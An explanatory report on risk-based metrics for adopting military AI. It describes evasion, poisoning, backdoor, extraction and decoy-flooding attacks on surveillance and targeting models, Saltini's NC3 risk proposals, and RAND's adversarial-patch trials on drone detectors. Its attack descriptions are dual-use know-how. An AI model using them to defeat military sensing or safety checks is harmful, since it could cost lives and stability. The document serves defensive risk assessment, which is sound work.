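# Measuring how AI vulnerabilities affect military functions: risk-based approaches to adopting military AI

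## AI vulnerabilities, military functions and the measures that connect them

Armed forces use AI to search surveillance imagery, pick out targets, steer drones, forecast demand for spare parts and draft plans. Most of these systems rest on machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An adversary can exploit that dependence on examples. An *AI vulnerability* is a property of an AI system, its data or its surroundings that an adversary can use to make the system fail, mislead or leak information. A *military function* is a task that a force needs to carry out, such as surveillance, targeting, navigation, logistics, planning or early warning of attack.

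The same vulnerability can matter little in one military function and a great deal in another. If a program mistakes one kind of truck for another, a supply depot has to redo its count, but a targeting cell can kill the driver. In March 2024 Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, a think tank in London, called for metrics that assess how AI vulnerabilities would affect each area in which a force adopts AI. Such metrics have to combine computer scientists' measurements of how often an attack fools a model with commanders' rough knowledge of how far a function can degrade before it stops being useful. There is little evidence that combines the two. DARPA called the operational security risks of battlefield AI largely unknown when it announced *SABER*, a programme to build a team that attacks the Pentagon's own battlefield AI.

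### How a learned system goes wrong

Engineers building a program to find missile launchers in aerial photographs first collect thousands of photographs and label the vehicles in each. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce a *loss function*, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call this the training stage. In the deployment stage, the trained model receives new, unlabelled photographs and returns predictions.

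At that point, the model has learned patterns of shape, colour and texture associated with the label "launcher" in the training photographs. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) compares this with German air reconnaissance before the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies set out inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais, and German analysts, who relied on shapes and markings in photographs, mistook them for real ones. Anyone at the site could have told the difference. Learned models have the same weakness, but it is more severe because they can depend on patterns that people don't notice. Changing a few pixels can be enough to alter the output.

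When somebody finds a programming mistake in ordinary software, security staff expect a programmer to correct a small piece of code and the vendor to send out a patch, as Lohn and Hoffman (2022) describe in *Securing AI*. A learned model seldom has a faulty line to correct, because its behaviour comes from data. Testers also lack a full specification to check it against. Engineers can state the right answer for any input to a program that adds up fuel deliveries, but nobody can write down the correct label for every photograph a drone might take, which is why a model has to be trained for that task.

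Testers therefore estimate performance from a sample, and the estimate holds only for conditions like those in the sample. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (National Academies, 2023), a study for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, states in its slides on the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) that comprehensive testing "is no longer feasible for many AI components".

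Once engineers know of an attack, they can retrain the model on correctly labelled examples of it. This helps but has drawbacks. Lohn and Hoffman report that the winning entry in a competition to harden image classifiers against small alterations fell in accuracy from 79% to 62% and needed additional training on more than a billion images. Alterations of the same type still worked more than half the time. Early indications from continuing research, which they described in 2022, suggested that retraining can also move a weakness instead of removing it. For example, a defence against changes that hide a tank may make it easier for an attacker to make the model detect tanks where there are none. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that researchers were still publishing defences that stronger attacks then broke, and that one team had circumvented 13 of them.

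### What an attacker can aim at

Security specialists sort attacks by the property they damage. According to *Hacking AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an attack on integrity causes mistakes, an attack on confidentiality causes leaks, and an attack on availability stops the system from functioning. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks*, by Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute (2022), gives military examples based on one hypothetical system that identifies enemy armoured vehicles.

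An *evasion attack* damages integrity by changing the input to a trained model. In one example, the enemy learns that the model was trained on tanks in desert camouflage and repaints its tanks in woodland colours. Formally, the attacker starts with an image *x* that the model *f* labels correctly and looks for a change *δ*, no larger than some limit *ε*, such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) gives a wrong label. In a digital file, the change may be too faint for a person to see. On a real tank, it has to be made with paint, netting or panels and keep working as distance, angle and light vary, which is one reason an attack that succeeds in a laboratory may not work on a battlefield.

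*Data poisoning* damages integrity earlier, during training. Starck and colleagues imagine an enemy that paints a red star on every armoured vehicle it expects a rival to photograph in peacetime. The rival's model learns to identify armoured vehicles by the star. When war breaks out, the enemy removes the stars so that the model misses the armoured vehicles, or paints stars on civilian vehicles so that the model flags them as combatants. Every training photograph is correctly labelled, so an audit of the labels would not detect the poisoning. A related method, the *backdoor*, plants a trigger in the training data. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears in an operational image. The National Academies committee judged testing for all possible triggers intractable and recommended monitoring a model's performance while it runs.

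Attacks on confidentiality extract either the model or information about its training data. To copy the model, an enemy could send out different types of vehicles and note which ones draw a response. With enough attempts and losses, it would learn what the system treats as a threat. The enemy might also be able to copy the model from a captured drone. To extract information about the data, the enemy tests whether a particular image was among the training examples. If the model was trained on secret photographs of a new weapon, the enemy can learn from a positive result that its rival has seen the weapon. These attacks need not cause any failure on the battlefield at the time, so the harm is easy to leave out of a measurement.

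Availability attacks deny users timely service. Vassilev and colleagues describe *energy-latency attacks*, whose inputs increase the computation a model needs. A surveillance drone with a small onboard processor is an obvious target. If every frame takes longer to process, the drone's alert arrives after the column it detected has moved on. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories add an aim that is important below, flooding a system's output with false positives.

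An intruder with access to the server can alter the model or switch it off without having to fool it with specially crafted images. Smith and Ingram, like the National Academies committee, think this kind of ordinary hacking is often the more practical threat.

The attacker's knowledge affects how well all these methods work. In a *white-box attack* the attacker knows the target model completely, including its structure, parameters and training data, and can calculate which change to each pixel pushes the output furthest in the wrong direction. Few real enemies know this much, but researchers assume it to test how a system performs in the worst case. In a *black-box attack* the attacker has no inside knowledge but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. That is a small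 number when the target is a commercial internet service, but a very large one if the enemy must send out a vehicle for each query.

An attacker who cannot query the target model at all may train a substitute and build a white-box attack on it, which quite often transfers to the target. Grey-box cases fall between black-box and white-box, and an adversary's level of access can change, since stealing a model turns a black-box problem into a white-box one. An *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack produces its intended effect, therefore means little without a statement of what the attacker knew.

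### From vulnerability to risk

A weakness that no enemy will ever use poses no risk, and neither does one whose exploitation costs the force nothing. The usual way to express this is a product:

*risk = likelihood of an attack × chance that the attack succeeds × consequence for the function*

The ingredients come from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 handbook for US government information systems. NIST treats risk as a combination of likelihood and harm, and splits likelihood into the chance that an adversary starts an attack and the chance that the attack, once started, does damage. The handbook prescribes no algorithm for combining these. Multiplication is the simplest choice, and it yields an expected loss over whatever period the assessor has fixed. (Much defence guidance uses severity scores instead.)

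Tests of AI systems mainly help estimate an attack's chance of success, but they define success differently from NIST. A laboratory counts an attack as successful when the model gives the wrong output, while NIST's chance of success refers to harm to the organisation. The two measures match only if every wrong output hurts the mission, and many wrong outputs do no harm in a system with a second sensor or an alert operator.

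Analysts have to estimate the likelihood of an attack from intelligence about an adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. This likelihood is often the least certain of the factors multiplied to estimate risk. If analysts can only place it between 10% and 80%, the risk estimate spans a factor of eight, however precisely a laboratory has measured the other factors. NIST suggests reporting such results as ranges.

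Consequences such as missed launchers, dead civilians and lost days can be compared on a single scale only by judging their relative worth. NIST allows an assessor to keep them separate and report risk as several values. The handbook also notes that the severity of a vulnerability generally depends on its context. This is the central difficulty for any force that wants to give a model a single security rating and then use it for six different functions.

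Multiplying the factors also fails to account for how a thinking opponent may change some of them in response to planners' work on others. NIST describes *threat shifting*, in which adversaries respond to a safeguard by changing their timing, target, resources or method. A force that hardens its detector against camouflage lowers the chance that camouflage succeeds, but makes the enemy more likely to turn to decoys. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, examined the equivalent formula as US agencies applied it to terrorism and argued that its limitations can undermine its use for deciding where to spend money on protection. The formula remains a good checklist of what an assessor has to find out, but anyone using it to rank defences needs to recalculate the product each time the defences change.

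### Model, system and mission metrics

A *model metric* measures the model's outputs alone. Examples are accuracy and the attack success rate, which RAND measured in its tests of surveillance AI. A *system metric* measures the model together with the sensors, data links, software and people around it, such as the delay between a photograph and a confirmed sighting or the number of alerts that operators can handle. A *mission metric* measures whether the military function is still performed, such as how many targets a unit finds or how many convoys arrive.

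Official American testing is divided in much the same way. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), distinguishes tests of the model alone, tests of the model inside a system, and operational tests, in which the system performs representative missions against realistic adversaries. Another set of tests covers how well the system helps people understand a situation and make decisions. The levels are separate because a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the next. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance.

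The mismatch can make an attack look more effective than it is. Lohn and Hoffman consider a pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher to hide it from an identification system, and point out that the deception could fail if a single frame from one badly shaded angle reveals the launcher. In a hypothetical case, the pattern defeats the detector in 90% of frames and a drone films the launcher for 30 frames. If each frame were an independent trial, the launcher's chance of escaping detection in all of them would be about 4% (0.9^30), and the surveillance function would be nearly intact despite the 90% attack success rate. But successive frames resemble one another, and a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, so the true chance of escape lies somewhere between 4% and 90%. Narrowing that range would require a test on moving footage.

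### A worked example: launchers, decoys and analysts

The mismatch can also hide the damage. The following case is invented, and its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

A force watches an area containing 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are missile launchers. Its detector flags 90% of the launchers and mistakenly flags 5% of the other vehicles, producing 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones. Although the detector is fairly good, only about 15% of its alerts are correct because launchers have a low *base rate*, the share of a population that belongs to the class someone is looking for. The force's analysts can check 60 alerts an hour and are assumed to recognise every launcher they look at, so they find all 9 flagged launchers within the hour.

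The enemy now fits cheap frames and tubes to some of its trucks. The detector still flags 90% of the launchers, but it also flags 20% of the other 990 vehicles, which adds 198 false alerts to the 9 correct ones. The analysts have time to check only 60 of the 207 alerts. If they choose at random, they check 29% of the alerts and find 2.6 launchers on average.

| Measure | Level | Without decoys | With decoys |
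|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | Model | 90% | 90% |
| Other vehicles flagged | Model | 5% | 20% |
| Alerts to check | System | about 59 | 207 |
| Alerts checked within the hour | System | all | 60 |
| Launchers found within the hour | Mission | 9 | about 2.6 |

The detection rate, the figure a supplier would be most likely to advertise, has not changed, but the force has lost more than two thirds of the benefit it wanted from the system. To do the same harm by evasion, the enemy would have had to cut the detection rate from 90% to 26%, and any test of the model would have revealed the drop. Each decoy causes an integrity failure, a truck with the wrong label. Together, the decoys affect the function like an attack on availability, because the launchers are in the queue but nobody reaches them in time.

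A tester who also tracked the false-alarm rate would have seen it quadruple. The effect of that increase depends on how many alerts the analysts can check. If they could check 207 an hour, the force would still find all 9 launchers. If they can check only 60, they can keep up until the false-alarm rate reaches about 5.2%, when 9 correct alerts and 51 false ones fill the hour. Above that rate, some alerts go unchecked and launchers can be missed. The force in the example was almost at this limit before the enemy did anything, and a rise to just 10% would already have cut the average number of launchers found to 5.

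The mission metric also gives the risk formula a usable measure of consequence. The decoys cause the force to find 6.4 fewer launchers an hour. A planner who assumed a 50% chance that decoys are used, and a 50% chance that they work this well if they are, would expect the search to find 0.5 × 0.5 × 6.4 = 1.6 fewer launchers an hour. A commander can compare that figure with the cost of more analysts.

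Starck and colleagues recommend keeping a human in the loop as a protection against evasion and poisoning. In this example a human checks every sighting that counts, and the attack works by using up the analysts' time. Vassilev and colleagues cite a similar case from civilian security, in which a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages passed its uncertain cases to analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 as deliberate attempts at deception, most of them simple tricks such as cropping or blurring an image. Military analysts could do better than checking alerts in random order by starting with those the detector scores highest. That would help against clumsy decoys but make matters worse if the enemy had built decoys that score higher than real launchers.

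## The 2024 proposal for metrics based on cyber risk

The damage in the decoy example is easy to calculate because the example gives every number. Armed forces seldom have such numbers for the AI systems they adopt. In *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, a commentary dated 19 March 2024, Saltini (2024) urged Western governments to develop them. She based the proposal on an argument about hacking and nuclear escalation.

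She argues that AI makes military systems vulnerable in ways that older equipment is not, and that defences are lagging behind. An attack often takes less expertise and money than designing and training the system it defeats, so poorer states and even non-state groups might use one against a stronger opponent. Making a model more resilient tends to reduce its performance, as it did with the hardened image classifier, and fixing one weakness can make another worse.

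Saltini argues that AI vulnerabilities could raise the risk of nuclear escalation even if AI doesn't control nuclear weapons. States detect attacks and direct their nuclear forces through a network of sensors, people and communication links called *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3). If a conventional surveillance system also reports to NC3, an adversary could tamper with the system's AI to convince leaders that an attack is coming. Saltini also thinks that the chance to deceive such systems could tempt one side to strike first. In an extreme case, failures spreading through networked conventional forces might leave a state so exposed that it considers a limited nuclear strike to restore deterrence.

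She assigns no probabilities to these steps, and the false alarm would happen only if the link to NC3 existed, the tampering worked and nobody caught the error in time. But even without nuclear escalation, the risk of losing convoys because of corrupted data is already a reason for a force to want the metrics.

Saltini recommends that states base decisions about adopting AI on risk and develop "metrics to assess how vulnerabilities would impact the area of AI integration". Saltini also recommends that states keep human oversight and the ability to return to manual control, fund research on defences, and keep AI out of critical nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) functions.

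Andrew Lohn, then at RAND, had made a similar request in a talk at a Stanford workshop in October 2019, summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020). He wanted safety and reliability metrics for defence AI, including measures of performance against an adversary who exploits weaknesses in a system's algorithms, implementation or data. He also suggested licensing AI systems, which would require deciding which tasks differ enough to need separate licences and how much a system or its environment can change before the system needs a new one. He thought metrics were not yet mature enough to make this easy. Licensing would require the assessor to specify the task, so a detector licensed to count trucks at a depot would need another licence before it could pick targets.

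### What the proposal leaves open

Saltini's commentary does not specify a unit for the metrics. An assessor could count hours of lost service, targets missed or people killed, and the ranking of systems would depend on which they chose. Suppose one attack shuts down a logistics system for two days and another makes a targeting system mistake one friendly vehicle for an enemy vehicle. The logistics attack causes more hours of lost service, but the targeting attack probably kills more people.

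The commentary also sets no threshold at which a force should delay or refuse a system. It doesn't specify who should assess the risk, or whether the data should come from laboratory attacks, field trials, past incidents or expert judgement. The developer knows the model, the unit knows the function and the intelligence service knows the adversary, but none of them can do the whole calculation alone. The developer and the unit may also want the system approved.

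Measuring each area of integration separately can also miss errors that pass from one area to another, which are Saltini's main worry. A vehicle detector might be rated low-risk for battlefield surveillance even though its reports also go to an early-warning centre. An assessor would have to trace the detector's output to everyone who uses it and include the harm at each stage.

### From a list of functions to three variables

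Four months before the commentary, Saltini had drafted a way to assess AI in nuclear systems. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, divides the metrics between the technology and its integration. The technological side covers transparency, adaptability to different tasks, performance, how the model improves with more data and computing power, and reliability. Reliability includes confident errors, cyber weaknesses and failures to follow human intentions. The integration side covers how much the AI does without supervision and where in NC3 it works, with four levels of impact:

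| Impact | Examples in the 2023 draft |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring system health, choosing communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting actions in a crisis, spotting preparations for a launch, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

She left the scoring system for later work but proposed using it to decide which models a moratorium in NC3 should cover. Whoever develops it will have to decide how a model's performance should affect its score. The draft associates larger and more capable models with new risks, so a scheme that added up the entries could rate an accurate detector as more dangerous than a poor one. That rating might make sense for a general-purpose model that its operators have stopped checking, but it would usually be wrong for a narrow detector.

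Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, reduces the assessment to three variables:

- the technological attributes of the model, including its vulnerabilities, robustness and reliability;
- the scope of the AI's role, either inside NC3 or in neighbouring systems that can affect it;
- the level of human control and redundancy, meaning other systems that can do the job if the AI fails.

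Counting neighbouring systems partly covers errors that spread. The 2023 list of metrics omitted redundancy, although experts at the European Leadership Network's tabletop exercises that year had stressed the value of separate early-warning systems that don't rely on the same AI data. Many participants preferred traditional systems to AI during the simulated crises, while younger ones were more inclined to trust the AI. The protection provided by the same formal level of human control may therefore depend on who is on duty.

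The brief illustrates how the variables interact. An opaque image-recognition model with no verification or backup would be very risky in early warning, but the same sort of model could be beneficial if engineers had largely dealt with its errors and cyber weaknesses and it worked alongside other systems. Saltini's "critical threshold" is that an AI failure should never have catastrophic consequences.

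This rule limits the consequence term in the risk formula however likely an attack is, which helps when the likelihood is hard to estimate. But no finite number of tests can prove that a wrong output will never lead to catastrophe. Designers would have to show that it cannot do so by any route, including routes through systems they don't control.

The rule is also little help with functions whose failure would be serious but not catastrophic. Most of the conventional systems in the 2024 commentary could pass it, so it would not help a commander decide which to fix first. The 2025 brief says the three variables can be used to quantify risk, but leaves the thresholds to research that the European Union might commission. For nuclear command, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) instead proposes a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch.

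### Supply forecasting and early warning compared

The following comparison is an illustration with invented numbers, and Saltini doesn't score either function this way.

A model forecasts how many fuel pumps a truck depot will need. The depot uses 10 a day and has 60 in reserve. An attacker corrupts the maintenance records used for training, so the model forecasts 7 a day and the supplier delivers 7. The reserve falls by 3 a day and runs out after 20 days. If clerks count the stock every week, they notice the problem on day 7. An emergency order takes 10 days, so it arrives on day 17, three days before the reserve runs out. If they count every 30 days, the order arrives on day 40, when the depot is already 60 pumps short.

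Another model examines infrared satellite images for missile launches, and an attacker makes it report one that never happened. Radar could reveal the mistake, but only 12 minutes after the supposed launch, when real missiles would have come into view. That would be soon enough if leaders have 20 minutes to decide, but too late if they think they must decide within 10.

| Variable | Supply forecasting | Early warning |
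|---|---|---|
| Technological attributes | Corrupted records cut the forecast by 30% | A deceptive input produces a false launch report |
| Scope of the AI's role | Sets deliveries of one part to one depot | Informs a decision about nuclear retaliation |
| Human control and redundancy | Weekly stock count, 3 days to spare | Radar check, 2 minutes late |
| Worst result if the control fails | Trucks out of service | Nuclear war by mistake |

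The bottom row determines which function needs the stricter limit. The time to spare is the time before an error does harm minus the time people need to notice and correct it. It shows whether human control can work in practice, in a unit that a commander can use. Under Saltini's rule, the early-warning model fails with a 10-minute deadline, while the supply model passes even with monthly counts. Yet the supply officer can prevent the whole shortage by switching to weekly counts, without changing the model.

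This margin depends on circumstances as well as on the system. If an offensive doubles pump use to 20 a day and deliveries stay at 7, the reserve runs out in less than five days, before a clerk counts the stock on day 7. An enemy who can choose the timing would have good reason to corrupt the forecast just before the offensive, so a score from a quiet month could be badly misleading.

The radar check also has to be independent of the satellite model. If an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving each of them, and the two fail independently, the chance of deceiving both is 1%. If they share a data link or software that the attacker can corrupt, the chance of deceiving both could be as high as 10%, in which case the backup would add no protection. An assessor who only records that a backup exists would miss this difference.

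### How easy are the attacks?

Saltini supports the claim that attacks are easy by comparing the resources needed to attack a system with those needed to build it, but she gives no figures. Even if her comparison is right, an attack that needs few resources can still fail if the attacker cannot reach the training data or place a deceptive object in front of the sensor.

Black-box attacks need few queries against civilian systems, which partly supports her. But military systems usually give attackers fewer opportunities to experiment, and RAND found some attacks on surveillance AI hard to carry out when it tested them. An enemy may also never learn whether an attack worked, which makes it difficult to improve the next one.

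Saltini's examples of hostile state activity are North Korean espionage and financial crime, and Russian interference in the 2016 US election. These are good evidence that governments will use cyber operations for strategic ends, but they don't show that anyone has fooled a military AI model. Some of the danger she describes could come from ordinary hacking, which needs no special skill with AI. A metric based on cyber risk should count it, because the depot runs out of pumps whether the attacker poisons the model or edits its forecast.

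Ease of attack probably varies between functions too. The maintenance records used by a supply model may pass through many depots and contractors, any of which an intruder could compromise. An early-warning model is likely to receive data from a few heavily guarded sensors. If so, the supply model is easier to attack, although losing the early-warning model would be more dangerous. An assessor who treated all attacks as equally easy would rank the two models by consequence alone and could leave the supply model unprotected.

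### Ranking functions without classified detail

Most information about NC3 is classified and the systems differ between countries, so outsiders can understand them only approximately, as Saltini acknowledges in the 2025 brief. That is enough for a rough ranking, such as putting autonomous retaliation above staff training. Public sources also describe the broad structure of nuclear command. For example, Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* places American NC3 in a wider system that also includes communications for the president and senior leaders and plans to keep the government running.

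Functions in the middle of the ranking are harder to place. Saltini's 2023 draft rates the impact of sensor data analysis as moderate and that of spotting launch preparations as high, but a program that looks for launch preparations in satellite images does both. Its proper rating depends on who receives the output, what else can confirm it and how long the recipients have to decide, which are the details a state is most likely to keep secret.

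Disagreement about where to ban AI also depends on these details. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. He expects AI to be useful throughout the system, and notes that the US National Security Commission on AI recommended restrictions specifically for decisions to use nuclear weapons. In her commentary, Saltini would exclude AI from "critical" NC3 functions but doesn't list them, and in her 2025 brief she accepts that some redundant uses could be beneficial. The two positions may be fairly close, depending on whether a system that informs a launch decision counts as critical.

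*Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (Bianco and Paul, July 2024) presents a Guardrails and Self-Assessment framework that covers the combined effects of six technologies, including AI, cyber operations and deepfakes, on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people operate it, and strategic risks to stability between states. The guardrails are recommendations and public pledges. The framework leaves the secret details to the states, and a checklist of open-ended questions helps each government examine its own systems without negotiating with anyone.

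The full checklist is in the European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2024). It recommends thorough testing, parallel systems and procedures for manual intervention to guard against malfunctions, and red-team exercises and other vulnerability tests to guard against cyber attacks. It includes questions about whether the state has identified the functions that most need backup in case of a malfunction, and whether there are measurable signs that staff rely too heavily on the technology. It also includes a question about what metrics and benchmarks the state uses in testing, but doesn't provide any itself.

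A defence ministry can answer these questions with classified data and publish nothing, which lets it give itself favourable answers that no outsider can check. Without common units, even an honest ministry would struggle to tell whether its risk had fallen since the previous assessment, or whether a backup for one function was worth more than a backup for another.

Simulation is one possible source of numbers. In *Technological complexity and risk reduction*, Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025) consider the kind of probabilistic analysis used in finance and public health ill-suited to nuclear brinkmanship, because there are few past cases and researchers disagree about how to classify them. Between October 2024 and February 2025, they tested an early prototype of a *digital twin*, a continuously updated virtual model, of high-level nuclear decision-making. They propose using such models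 to test whether the guardrails reduce risk. Researchers could then change one safeguard at a time and compare the results. But the number of simulated crises that end in escalation depends on the designers' assumptions about how leaders behave, so it should not be read as the probability of a real war.

For the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes assessors who could see the classified details. It recommends that Strategic Command, DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration and Pentagon policy offices write a standard framework together. Some of these bodies also develop or operate the systems, so they would be somewhat less independent than outside assessors. The assessors could publish the questions, units and pass marks while keeping the measurements secret. Outsiders could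 then judge whether 2 minutes to spare was an acceptable standard for an early-warning check, but they would still have to trust the government's word that its system met that standard.

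## RAND's tests of attacks on surveillance AI

To apply Saltini's three variables to a surveillance system, a commander needs measurements of how often attacks on it work outside a laboratory. RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, tried to measure this in a study released in December 2022. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies.

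The tests follow an imagined contest in which Blue, the American side, searches for a valuable asset that belongs to Red. Blue collects camera images, radar data and intercepted signals, but its analysts can look at only a small part of this material, so AI models search it and people check what the models flag. Red can try to hide the asset or set out decoys to waste the analysts' time. Zhang and colleagues tested only hiding. They also assumed that Red couldn't get into Blue's computers, because an intruder there could do worse things than trick a detector. Red therefore had to alter the physical scene or the signal it transmitted, although several of the experiments simulated this by editing the data directly.

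### What an attacker gains from knowing the model

The first experiment used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny images in ten equally common classes, such as cars, dogs and ships. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier that labelled 73% of unaltered images correctly. They then tested attacks on it at five levels of attacker knowledge. When Red lacked a copy of Blue's model, it used a substitute model to design its attack.

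| What Red knows about Blue's model | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing (black-box) | 18% |
| The training data | 16% |
| The architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged | 15% |
| The training data and the architecture | 10% |
| Everything, including the parameters (white-box) | 8% |

A model that guessed at random among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so the two best-informed attacks made Blue's model useless. But the black-box attack alone caused most of the loss in accuracy. Knowing the data lowered accuracy by another 2 percentage points, knowing the architecture by 3, and knowing both by 8, which suggests that Blue gains something by keeping either one secret. The gain is very small here, since nobody would run a surveillance system that is wrong 84% of the time.

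Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon prioritize protecting parameters and training data, but their figures support this only weakly. Once Red had the data and the architecture, the parameters added just 2 points. They acknowledge in a note that the advantage was minor and expect it to vary by case. CIFAR-10 is also very uniform, which may have made it easy for Red to train a close substitute. When they blurred Red's training images to imitate a different sensor, Blue's accuracy under attack rose from 18% to 20%. An enemy with no pictures from Blue's sensors might do considerably worse, and would first have to collect and label its own data.

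Two defences had serious drawbacks. Blue could split its training data three ways, train three models and swap in a new one whenever Red stole the model in use. But each model then learns from only a third of the data, and accuracy under the black-box attack was only 10–12%. Scrambling the pixels before they reach the model made Red's attacks much less effective but cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

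### Printed patches on a Jeep

Surveillance usually needs a *detector*, which draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it, rather than a classifier, which gives the whole picture one label. RAND's team drove a Jeep around a property in the California desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed *adversarial patches* to the Jeep and laid others along its route. These patches are printed patterns computed to disrupt a model. Red had full knowledge of the detectors. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial more fully.

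The team first added the patches digitally to existing images and scored the detectors by *mean average precision* (mAP). *Recall* is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and *precision* is the share of the boxes it draws that are correct. A box is correct if it has the right label and overlaps the object's true box enough. To calculate average precision, testers rank the boxes by the detector's confidence, work down the list, and average the precision at each point where another real object is found. The mAP is the mean of these averages across all object classes and runs from 0% to 100%. Hartnett and colleagues also averaged the scores over required overlaps from 50% to 95%.

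For example, a detector that finds both of two trucks and nothing else has an average precision of 100%. Suppose a patch then produces ten false boxes with higher confidence than either truck. The detector still finds both trucks, but precision is 1/11 at the first truck and 2/12 at the second, so average precision falls to 13%. A large drop in mAP can therefore mean either that the detector misses the objects or that it still finds them but also reports many false alarms.

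Both seem to have happened in the digital tests. For a detector trained on aerial pictures of cars, the larger patch cut mAP from 45% to zero and recall from 62% to 1%. For a detector trained on drone pictures of a Humvee, mAP fell from 71% to 2%, but recall only fell from 77% to 73%. The recall figure allows up to 100 boxes per image, so an analyst might have had to look through many false ones. A third detector, trained on satellite images, scored only 5% before the attack, so its score could not fall much. Zhang and colleagues summarize these results as detection rates falling nearly to zero, which fits the car detector but not the Humvee detector, where the patch worked as a decoy.

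Part of the drop in the car detector's accuracy came from the patch covering some of the image. A randomly coloured patch of the same size reduced the car detector's mAP to 27% but had no effect on the Humvee detector's.

The printed patches were much less effective. Zhang and colleagues report that they interfered with detection at about 100 feet (30 metres) but stopped working higher up. In their examples, the detector drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one, so an analyst would still have found it. Hartnett and colleagues wanted the detector to draw false boxes on the patch and miss objects around it, but they found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. The two accounts are compatible, but together they weaken the 100-foot finding, which is based on example frames and has no success rate for each altitude.

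The printed patches were also much too small for the scene. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimetres, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents a square 48 metres across. The team printed it 4 feet (1.2 metres) across, about one-fortieth of that width. In a digital check, shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size removed the effect. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main reason the attack failed. Close-up phone pictures of the printed patches did produce false detections, so printing alone had not made them ineffective. An attacker who designed a patch for the right scale might do better.

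Altitude matters because it affects how many camera pixels cover the patch. With the same camera, a patch would have to be 1,000 feet wide to look as large from 25,000 feet as a 4-foot patch does from 100 feet. This is why Zhang and colleagues expect Red to need patches at least the size of football fields, which would only make sense for targets that seldom move. A lens with ten times the magnification would reduce the width to 100 feet. One patch is unlikely to work at all sizes, so Zhang and colleagues recommend that Blue enlarge and shrink each picture and run detectors on every version, but they did not test this.

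### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a nearly perfect patch would not hide a moving vehicle from video. If the patch works in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the detector finds the vehicle in 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 frames a second, or once every 3.3 seconds. They consider this enough for a clever algorithm to track the vehicle. In an endnote, they add that their argument assumes errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

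Misses in successive frames are rarely independent because the frames look so alike, as in the earlier case of the painted missile launcher. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, call the independence assumption unrealistic for complex detectors that report frequently. They describe a car that a laser-based detector had followed for some time and then missed three times in a row, although the car was still there. A tracker that assumes independent misses, each with a 5% chance, calculates only an 11% chance that the car still exists, compared with 87.5% for one that allows for persistent misses. A patch that travels with the vehicle is likely to cause persistent misses too.

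The effect on RAND's figure is easy to calculate. Suppose that the detector still finds the vehicle in a share *p* of all frames, at *f* frames a second, but that its successes come in runs of *L* frames. The average time from the start of one run to the start of the next is

*T* = *L* / (*p* × *f*)

With *p* = 1% and *f* = 30, single-frame sightings come every 3.3 seconds, but one-second sightings come every 100 seconds. The table applies this to a drone that films a vehicle for one minute. The last column assumes that the minute divides into blocks, and that the detector sees the vehicle either throughout a block or not at all.

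| Length of each sighting | Average time between sightings | Chance of any sighting in one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 3.3 seconds | almost 100% |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 45% |
| The whole minute | 100 minutes | 1% |

The attack success rate is 99% in every row.

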